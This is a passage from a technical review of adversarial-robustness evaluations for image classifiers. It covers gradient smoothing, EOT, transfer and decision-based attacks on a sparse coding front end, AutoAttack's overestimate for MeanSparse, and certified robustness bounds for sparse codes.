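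The smoothed attack still left 30.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to almost zero. The networks may differ, since their accuracies under plain PGD were not the same, and the smoothed attack used only 16 points, compared with 20,000 in the earlier attack. If Tramèr and colleagues used loss values, the jumps that gradient averaging misses could also explain part of the gap. The 30.7% is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the earlier result is good reason to think the bound is loose.

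Eustratiadis and colleagues also prove a bound on the sampling error, but it offers little assurance here. The theorem assumes a Lipschitz network, one whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. A network with jumps has no such multiple, so the theorem does not cover k-winners-take-all and would not cover a ternary front end. The theorem also bounds the error in the averaged loss, but the attack uses averaged gradients.

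Even for a network that satisfies the assumption, the bound is too loose at the settings used. Let K be the largest rate at which the loss can change with the image. For a CIFAR-10 image, 16 samples, σ = 0.05 and 95% confidence, the formula allows an error of about 2.5K. This is larger than K, which the proof takes as the full range over which the loss can vary, so the bound doesn't rule out any possible error.

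σ therefore has to be chosen by experiment. With too little noise, all the points give nearly the same gradient and the smoothing has no effect. With too much, the points are so unlike the image that their gradients no longer help. The attack worked best near σ = 0.05, which the researchers give for normalised images. This is about 13/255 if "normalised" means pixel values between 0 and 1, but closer to 3/255 if it means dividing CIFAR-10 pixel values by their standard deviation, as is common, so reusing the value requires knowing which scale was meant.

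They added the same smoothing to ZOO, the attack that changes one pixel value at a time. This lowered the accuracy of k-winners-take-all on CIFAR-10 from 70.2% to 64.5%, a much smaller drop than smoothing produced with PGD.

### Smoothing and EOT together

A model with random parts can also have a rugged loss, in which case EOT and smoothing address different problems. EOT estimates the model's average gradient at the current image, and smoothing shows whether that gradient is typical of nearby inputs. Eustratiadis and colleagues tested both on four defences that add random noise inside the network, using ten PGD steps on CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy under each attack.

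| Defence | Neither | 16 nearby inputs | 16 EOT draws | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric noise injection | 50.6% | 48.7% | 49.1% | 34.8% |
| Learn2Perturb | 58.9% | 55.0% | 54.4% | 47.2% |
| SE-SNN | 46.6% | 39.7% | 39.5% | 21.3% |
| Weight-covariance alignment | 72.0% | 61.1% | 58.4% | 53.3% |

The researchers conclude that the two methods are complementary. The combination was the strongest attack against every defence, but it used 16 × 16 = 256 gradients per step, compared with 16 for either method alone. They also tried each method alone with up to 32 samples, and neither method matched the combination, but a fair comparison would give each one 256.

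An attacker who can compute 256 gradients can draw a new noisy input for every random draw of the model, instead of making 16 draws at each of 16 inputs. Both methods estimate the same average, but the first has less variance because it covers 256 different inputs.

EOT does some smoothing on the 2020 sparse coding defence. Each of its 40 draws passes a different random subset of coefficients to the decoder, so the attack averages the decoder's gradient over many different codes. But the input is the same in every draw, so the selection step gives the same result and no coefficient moves closer to its threshold. The published attacks on this version did not smooth over nearby inputs.

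### The 40-point test on the sparse code

Bakiskan and colleagues tested such smoothing on the 2021 defence. They kept the surrogate derivative for the activation and, at each step, averaged the gradients over 40 points whose pixel values all lay within one step size of the current image. To save time, they used 20 steps and one restart instead of the usual 40 steps and at least ten restarts. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point on the models they tried, so they left smoothing out of their reported attacks.

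That was a sensible use of limited computation. Smoothing multiplied the computation per step by 40, whereas raising the number of restarts from 10 to 100 multiplied the total computation by ten and lowered accuracy by 8.5 points at T = 15. But the test used a far smaller radius than the attacks on k-winners-take-all.

| Attack | Quantity averaged | Points per step | Noise per pixel value | Steps | Evaluations per image |
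|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakiskan and colleagues | Surrogate gradients | 40 | At most one step, normally 1/255 | 20 | 800 |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Loss values, or gradients as printed | 20,000 | Standard deviation 8/255 | 100 | 2,000,000 |
| Eustratiadis and colleagues | True gradients | 16 | Standard deviation 0.05 | 10 or 100 | 160 or 1,600 |

The 40 points had nearly the same coefficients. An atom has unit length, so independent pixel noise shifts its coefficient with the same standard deviation as the noise, which is about 0.0023 if the points were uniformly distributed within 1/255. The surrogate derivative already averages over noise with a standard deviation of 0.227 if the group's steepness of 4.0 corresponds to a width of 0.25, and over wider noise on the other reading. The extra smoothing was therefore at least a hundred times narrower than the surrogate's own, and the surrogate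 hardly changes over such a distance.

The next table gives the probability that noise switches the example atom's code. An attacker limited to 8/255 could switch it at all four coefficient values.

| Coefficient | Pixel noise within 1/255 | Normal pixel noise, σ = 8/255 | Logistic noise implied by the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.002% | 38% | 48% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 17% | 44% |
| 0.55 | 0 | 0.6% | 35% |
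| 0.60 | 0 | 0.002% | 26% |

At nearly all of the 40 points, the real code was therefore the same as at the current image, except for a few coefficients that were almost exactly at a threshold or a selection cut-off. The decoder and classifier received nearly the same input each time and returned nearly the same gradient, so averaging the 40 gradients can't change the attack much.

The null result rules out a wildly fluctuating surrogate gradient as the explanation for the defence's score. If the gradient had varied that much between nearby points, as the gradient of k-winners-take-all does, averaging would probably have made the attack noticeably stronger. The gradient seems to be stable over the distance of one step.

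A stable gradient can still point in the wrong direction. Averaging does not remove an error that is the same at all 40 points, and the known weaknesses of the direct attack produce errors of this kind. In the six-coefficient patch with T = 3, the fourth coefficient was 0.03 smaller than the third and got no gradient. If the two atoms are perpendicular, noise within 1/255 would have to produce a shift of about nine standard deviations to swap them, so the fourth gets no gradient at any of the points. In the example where the loss rises only if two codes switch on together, the coefficients of 0.45 are 0.021 below their thresholds. Noise within 1/255 can shift them by at most 0.020, so the average gradient is still exactly zero.

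With normal noise of 8/255, the fourth coefficient overtakes the third at about a quarter of the points, and the gradient passes through the fourth at those points. In the two-code example, each code switches on at about a quarter of the points, and the loss then becomes sensitive to the other code. Repeating the 40-point test at this radius would take no more computation than the original and could reveal both errors. Wider noise might also make the image unrecognisable to the classifier and spoil the gradient, so an evaluator should try several radii.

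The surrogate derivative would still be necessary, because noise at σ = 8/255 almost never switches a code whose coefficient is 0.60. The noise would need a standard deviation of about 40/255 at every pixel to cover the attacker's full reach of 0.157. The surrogate covers that range without altering the image, because it widens the threshold directly.

A loss-value attack like that of Tramèr and colleagues would be a useful independent check, since it needs no surrogate and includes the effects of selection and the decoder. Its success would expose errors in the surrogate gradient, but failure would prove little because the attack responds only to coefficients fairly close to a threshold or a cut-off. The check is practical on a small sample. In 2020, an attack with 800 gradients per image took 3.5 hours on one graphics card, presumably for all 10,000 test images. At that rate, 100 steps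 with 20,000 points per step would take about 88 hours for 100 images. The actual time would probably be shorter, because loss values need no backward pass.

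## What the attack results show about robustness

In 2021, Bakiskan and colleagues compared their sparse coding defence with three other networks that use the same ResNet-32 classifier on CIFAR-10. One had no defence, one used adversarial training with PGD, and one used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between predictions on the clean and the perturbed image. Every white-box attack took 40 steps from each of 100 random starting points. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

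| Model | Clean | l∞, 8/255 | l∞, 8/255, Carlini–Wagner loss | l2, 0.6 | l1, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| TRADES | 75.17 | 45.79 | 42.87 | 51.35 | 21.15 |
| Adversarial training | 79.41 | 43.27 | 42.03 | 52.09 | 19.98 |
| Sparse coding, T = 15 | 85.45 | 37.33 | 37.35 | 60.47 | 47.13 |

With the Carlini–Wagner loss, PGD is used to raise the score of the best wrong class above that of the correct one. This loss lowers the accuracy of adversarial training by 1.2 points and of TRADES by 2.9, but doesn't change that of the sparse coding defence. If we take each model's lower accuracy, sparse coding is about five points behind both under the l∞ limit, for which the group chose its thresholds.

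Sparse coding leads under the other two limits, but part of that lead comes from its higher clean accuracy. Under the l2 limit, it still correctly classifies 71% of the images it gets right when clean, against 66% for adversarial training and 68% for TRADES. The l1 lead is much larger, at 55% against 25% and 28%. Both of the other models were trained only on l∞ perturbations, and the group points out that such models do less well against other kinds.

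There are two reasons to treat the l2 and l1 scores with more caution than the l∞ score. First, all the attacks used the same surrogate steepness, but larger changes to a coefficient call for a wider surrogate, and an attacker with an l2 budget of 0.6 can move a single coefficient by up to 0.6, compared with 0.157 for the example atom under the l∞ limit. Second, the l1 attack divides the gradient by its l1 norm, which spreads each step over all the pixel values, whereas the steepest step under an l1 limit would change only the value with the largest derivative.

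All the l∞ scores are low by current standards. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, tests them with AutoAttack at the same limit of 8/255. In April 2026, its best CIFAR-10 model had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. That model is a far larger network trained with 300 million synthetic images, so the 36-point gap to the sparse coding defence is not a fair comparison of the two methods. Still, the defence's 37.33% would be unremarkable today even if no better attack existed.

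### Restarts help and extra steps do not

At T = 15, increasing the number of 40-step restarts from 10 to 100 lowered accuracy from 46.89% to 38.43%. Bakiskan and colleagues also tried a single run of 1,000 steps at half the step size, which left accuracy at 57.13%. That is about ten points higher than with ten restarts, although the single run used two and a half times as many gradients.

These settings differ in several respects at once, and the group gives no score for a single 40-step run, but one can be estimated. Going from 10 to 100 restarts cut accuracy from 46.89% to 38.43%, multiplying it by 0.82. If going from one to ten restarts did the same, a single 40-step run would have left accuracy at 46.89/0.82, or 57.2%, almost exactly where the 1,000-step run left it. The same calculation works for the other values of T.

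| T | One 40-step run, estimated | One 1,000-step run, measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% | 59.9% |
| 2 | 61.2% | 61.4% |
| 5 | 60.5% | 60.4% |
| 10 | 59.2% | 60.1% |
| 15 | 57.2% | 57.1% |
| 20 | 51.4% | 51.4% |

The estimate assumes a constant factor for every tenfold increase in restarts, which isn't guaranteed. Still, it is within a point of the measured value for five of the six models, which suggests that 25 times as many steps gave the attacker almost no advantage.

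A PGD run probably settles early, because if the surrogate gradient keeps the same sign at a pixel value, PGD pushes that value to the edge of its range within 16 steps of 1/255 and holds it there. A new starting point can make the encoder produce a slightly different code, which can send the attack in a different direction. On ordinary networks, Mądry and colleagues found that runs from different starting points ended at nearly the same loss, so an attacker gains little from trying many. On the sparse coding defence, whether the attack succeeds often depends on the starting point.

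The adversarially trained models behave more as expected, scoring almost the same under two different attacks. Bakiskan and colleagues attacked them with 100 steps and 50 restarts in 2020, and with 40 steps and 100 restarts in 2021. The lowest score for adversarial training was 42.05% in 2020 and 42.03% in 2021, and TRADES scored 45.79% under plain PGD both times. The two attacks took similar amounts of computation, so these results don't prove that the scores have levelled off, but they show no sign that the extra restarts mattered.

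The sparse coding defence's accuracy was still falling when the group stopped adding restarts. With the top-U gradient, which gave the published 37.33%, going from 10 to 100 restarts multiplied accuracy by 0.84. If another tenfold increase had the same effect, accuracy would fall to about 31%. This extrapolation from two points may well be wrong, but it is easy to test on part of the test set. At the speed of the 2020 attack, running 1,000 restarts of 40 steps on 1,000 images would take about 18 hours on one graphics card.

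The attack may also succeed on more images without more computation. The paper describes choosing a successful restart after each run has finished, which suggests that the group tested only the final perturbation. The forward pass already gives the predicted label at every step, so the attack could count an image as broken as soon as the label is wrong. This would help most in the 1,000-step run, if the perturbation alternates between succeeding and failing.

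### When the better-informed attack does worse

The 2020 experiments contain a clearer sign of gradient masking. The group attacked the random version of the defence directly, using surrogate derivatives, and also transferred perturbations from a related model whose decoder reproduces the image. They then removed one encoder step at a time and retrained. For comparison, they ran both attacks on three models without the dictionary encoder.

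| Model | Clean | Direct attack | Best transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete defence | 80.06% | 61.28% | 39.53% |
| Without the ternary activation | 81.68% | 38.48% | 37.95% |
| Without random dropping | 76.93% | 76.61% | 34.68% |
| Without top-T selection | 65.72% | 23.35% | 29.95% |
| Trained sparse autoencoder | 91.33% | 0.06% | 71.88% |
| Ordinary classifier with random dropping | 88.22% | 0.08% | 66.05% |
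| Ordinary classifier behind a Gaussian blur | 91.59% | 0.00% | 72.80% |

In the last three rows, where the gradient is usable, the direct attack breaks almost every image, and the transfer attack does far less damage because its perturbations were made for another kind of model. On the complete defence, however, the transfer attack does 22 points more damage than the direct one. The transfer attack is helped by a source model that shares the target's encoder, but the direct attack has more information about the target and still does less damage, probably because its surrogate gradient is poor.

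The two attacks also lead to very different estimates of how much each encoder step contributes. If we take the lower score in each row, the ternary activation adds only 1.6 points of robust accuracy, though it appears to add 23 under the direct attack. Random dropping adds 4.9 points, though it appears to reduce robust accuracy by 15 under the direct attack.

Random dropping probably helps the direct attacker because averaging over 40 draws shows how the decoder responds to many different codes. Without dropping, every gradient comes from a single code, and the direct attack hardly lowers accuracy.

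Removing top-T selection lowers accuracy under attack by 16 points by the lower score, more than removing either of the other steps. Some of that comes from a 14-point fall in clean accuracy, but the share of correctly classified images that remain correct under attack also falls, from 49% to 36%. This fits the theoretical argument that keeping few coefficients limits the attacker. However, all these robustness figures are upper bounds, and a better attack could change the ranking of the steps again.

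The group reported that the 2020 version of its defence would have beaten adversarial training by 19 points without the transfer attack, but is 2.5 points behind once that attack is included. On the larger images of Imagenette, the defence stayed ahead even under the transfer attack, with 65.45% at a limit of 8/255, against 53.32% for adversarial training and 59.46% for TRADES. Bakiskan suggests in his dissertation that a patch covers less of a large image and therefore varies less, so the code loses less information. The group noted that adversarial training may suffer from the small training set of 9,469 images.

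The 2021 paper reports no score for the transfer attack that was strongest in the 2020 paper, so the closest comparison uses the encoder that keeps one coefficient per patch, which appears in both.

| One coefficient per patch | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2020, direct attack | 65.82% |
| 2020, transfer attack | 39.42% |
| 2021, direct attack, 10 restarts | 44.79% |
| 2021, direct attack, 100 restarts | 34.89% |

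By 2021, the direct attack had become stronger than the old transfer attack, which counts in the defenders' favour. The 37.33% at T = 15 is a much tighter bound than the 61.28% of the year before. But the two attacks take their gradients from very different places, so they will probably break partly different images. Running the transfer attack on the 2021 model as well, and counting an image as broken if either attack succeeds, could lower the score but not raise it.

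### Attacks that do not use gradients

Bakiskan and colleagues did much more than run PGD to test their defence. They checked their attack code against two public libraries and raised the perturbation limit until accuracy reached zero, although noise alone can reduce a classifier's accuracy that far if the limit is large enough. Each backward pass through their 2020 model took 5.4 times as much computation as one through an adversarially trained network, mainly because the decoder has many filters, so they had good reason to limit how much computation their attacks used.

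Their best evidence against gradient masking comes from decision-based attacks, which use only the predicted label and so are unaffected by zero gradients. The Boundary attack starts from an image that the model assigns to another class and moves it step by step towards the original, keeping only moves that leave the label wrong. HopSkipJump works similarly, but at each stage it uses the model's labels for many random points near the decision boundary to estimate the boundary's orientation. Neither attack has a fixed limit on perturbation size, so the group reports the average l2 length of successful perturbations. A larger value means the attacker needed a larger change.

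| Model | Boundary attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Adversarial training | 0.88 | 2.08 |
| TRADES | 0.91 | 2.00 |
| Sparse coding, T = 15 | 3.04 | 3.43 |

Both attacks needed larger perturbations against the sparse coding defence than against adversarial training, by a factor of 3.5 under the first attack and 1.6 under the second. It is hard to tell how much of this difference is due to robustness, because an attack that searches badly also returns large perturbations. HopSkipJump evidently searched badly, since its perturbations on the adversarially trained model were more than twice as long as those the Boundary attack found.

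The group's white-box results allow a similar check on the Boundary attack. Changing all 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an l2 length of 1.74. PGD broke 56% of the correctly classified images at that limit, so at least 56% of them have a harmful perturbation no longer than 1.74. Assuming the reported average of 3.04 covers the correctly classified images, it could be the true average only if the remaining 44% needed an average length of at least 4.7, equivalent to changing every pixel value by 22/255. Some images may be that robust, but it seems more likely that the Boundary attack often stopped far from the smallest perturbation.

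The shape of the decision boundary may explain why. With a ternary code, the label usually changes because one coefficient crosses its threshold or overtakes another at the selection cut-off. Near such a point, the boundary is flat, and its normal is set by one or two atoms in a single patch. HopSkipJump's random samples there only give information about that patch's 48 pixel values, out of 3,072. Sampling over a wider area, as gradient smoothing does, would reveal more. Decision-based attacks avoid the zero gradient, but the jumps in the code can still slow them down.

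ZOO fooled the defence on 7 of 100 images, but this is hardly any evidence of robustness, because changing one pixel value at a time rarely moves a coefficient across a threshold. The perturbations that worked had an average length of 0.04, a third of what the Boundary attack needed on the undefended network, so those images must already have been close to being misclassified. PGD found harmful perturbations for more than half of the images, so ZOO's failure on the other 93 can't mean that none exist.

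*Beware the Black-Box* warns that gradient masking can defeat any attack that estimates gradients from a model's scores. It proposes training a new network to imitate the target instead. The attacker submits training images to the target, trains the new network on the labels it returns, and computes perturbations on that network. Of nine defences published from 2018 onwards, seven improved security by less than 25% over an undefended network under black-box attacks. The 2021 paper gives no scores for its transfer attacks, so it is unclear how well a source model trained this way would do against the sparse coding defence.

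### A sparse layer that misled AutoAttack

There is no known independent re-test of the 2021 front end with AutoAttack or Square Attack. The group moved on to other designs, and Bakiskan's dissertation repeats the published scores for this one. He ran AutoAttack on a later kind of network, which has no sparse coding front end and is instead trained to produce a few strong activations in its early layers. With perturbations limited to 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit, that network kept 21.5% accuracy, compared with 10.4% for its ordinary counterpart. He concludes that the defences in the dissertation approach the robustness of adversarial training but do not exceed it.

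Running AutoAttack unchanged on a ternary front end would reveal little about its robustness. Three of its four attacks follow gradients and would fail because the activation has no usable gradient. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square blocks of the image and keeps a change if it makes the scores worse. Changing a whole block can move a coefficient much further than changing a single pixel value, so Square Attack should do better than ZOO. But it shifts the colour uniformly within each block, and an atom with light and dark halves barely responds to that unless the edge of the block falls between them.

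MeanSparse, a sparsifying layer from 2024, shows how much an unchanged AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. Its designers insert it into an adversarially trained network. The layer replaces any feature close to its average value with that average, which removes small variations and their gradient. RobustBench scores each such model under both AutoAttack and the strongest known attack, which for MeanSparse is an adaptive form of PGD with a backward-pass approximation (BPDA).

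| Dataset | Original network, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, the layer seems to add 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and, according to RobustBench, 2.1 points on CIFAR-100. When the attack uses a replacement derivative, both gains disappear and the models score slightly below the networks they started from. AutoAttack's gradient-free component did not reveal the problem on either dataset.

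The effect is small here because the underlying networks are robust even without the layer. The ternary front end sits before a classifier that has no other protection, and its activation blocks the gradient completely, so the error in its measured robustness could be larger. A useful re-test would use the surrogate derivatives in the backward pass and run AutoAttack's adaptive PGD, which shortens its steps when progress stops, along with the transfer attack and Square Attack. It would count an image as broken if any of these attacks succeeds.

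More recent work on sparsity does not fill the gap because it mostly tests its own models. For example, the 2025 paper *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* compares sparse principal components with ordinary ones on handwritten digits and a two-class version of CIFAR-10. It is relevant here mainly because it also proves a result about robustness without running an attack.

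### Certificates for sparse codes

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a given size can change a model's prediction for a given image. The share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that have such a proof is a lower bound on its accuracy under the best possible attack of that size. This bound does not depend on how well anyone attacks the model, so missing gradients cannot inflate it.

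The 2025 paper starts with a simple case. A matrix W projects the image x onto sparse principal components, and a linear classifier with weights u chooses between two classes by the sign of uᵀWx + b. If the correct label y is 1 or −1, the classifier is right when the margin

$$m(x)=y\,(u^{\top}Wx+b)$$

is positive. A perturbation with no entry above ε can lower the margin by at most ε‖Wᵀu‖₁, by the same argument that bounds the shift in a coefficient. The prediction is therefore safe whenever

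$$\epsilon<\frac{m(x)}{\|W^{\top}u\|_1}.$$

This is exact for a linear classifier. If ε exceeds the ratio and pixel values can go as high or low as the attacker needs, a harmful perturbation exists.

Sparsity can help by shrinking the denominator. A component of length 1 spread evenly over all 784 pixels of a digit has an l1 norm of 28. Spread over only 16 pixels, its l1 norm is 4, so the attacker has a seventh of the influence on it. But the certificate depends on the ratio of the margin to the denominator, and the paper's argument covers only the denominator. Sparser components may also separate the classes less well, which would lower the margin. For a nonlinear classifier after the projection, the paper offers only a looser bound, based on how fast the classifier's output can change.

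Robustness is harder to certify for the code from an iterative solver than for a projection, because the code is not a linear function of the input. In *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020) prove a certificate for this nonlinear case, assuming a linear classifier that receives the code and a limit on the l2 norm of the perturbation. One can derive a bound of this type in three steps. Let a be the code that minimises ½‖x − Da‖₂² + λ‖a‖₁ for a dictionary D of unit-length atoms, and let ν be the largest l2 norm allowed for a perturbation.

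1. Let r = x − Da be the part of the input that the code leaves unexplained. It is the point closest to x in a convex set, namely the set of vectors whose inner product with every atom is at most λ in absolute value. Moving x by ν therefore moves r by at most ν. Active atoms have an inner product with r of exactly λ or −λ, so any atom whose inner product is smaller than λ − ν in absolute value stays inactive under every permitted perturbation.
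2. Let S be the set of remaining atoms, which could be active, and let κ be the smallest singular value of the part of the dictionary that contains them. The explained part Da also moves by at most ν, so the code itself moves by at most ν/κ.
3. If the score of class k is w_kᵀa, the prediction cannot change as long as the correct class y leads every other class k by more than ‖w_y − w_k‖₂ν/κ.

Suppose κ is 0.8, the difference between any two classes' weight vectors has length at most 2, and the correct class leads by 0.4. The prediction is then safe for every perturbation shorter than 0.16, provided that S was computed for a ν of at least 0.16. Changing all 48 values of a patch by 8/255, the usual l∞ limit, gives a perturbation of length 0.22, so this certificate would not cover that limit even for a single patch.

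The bound weakens quickly when the dictionary contains similar atoms. Two atoms with an inner product of 0.8 have a κ of about 0.45, so the code can move more than twice as far as the input. If the atoms in S are not linearly independent, κ is zero and there is no certificate. With 48 values per patch, a certificate therefore requires S to contain at most 48 of the dictionary's 500 atoms.

The second step fails for the Santa Barbara front end because its code either stays the same or jumps by the l1 norm of an atom, rather than changing in proportion to the perturbation. The thresholds limit which codes an attacker can reach, so a proof is still possible in principle. It would have to show that the decoder and the ResNet return the correct label for every reachable code, including those that arise from changes in the selection. Standard methods for such proofs track a range of possible values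 through each layer, and the ranges widen with each one, so on a 32-layer network without special training they would probably certify very few images. Bakiskan and colleagues give no certificates for the defence, so its accuracy under the best possible l∞ attack at 8/255 could be anywhere from close to zero to 37.33%.
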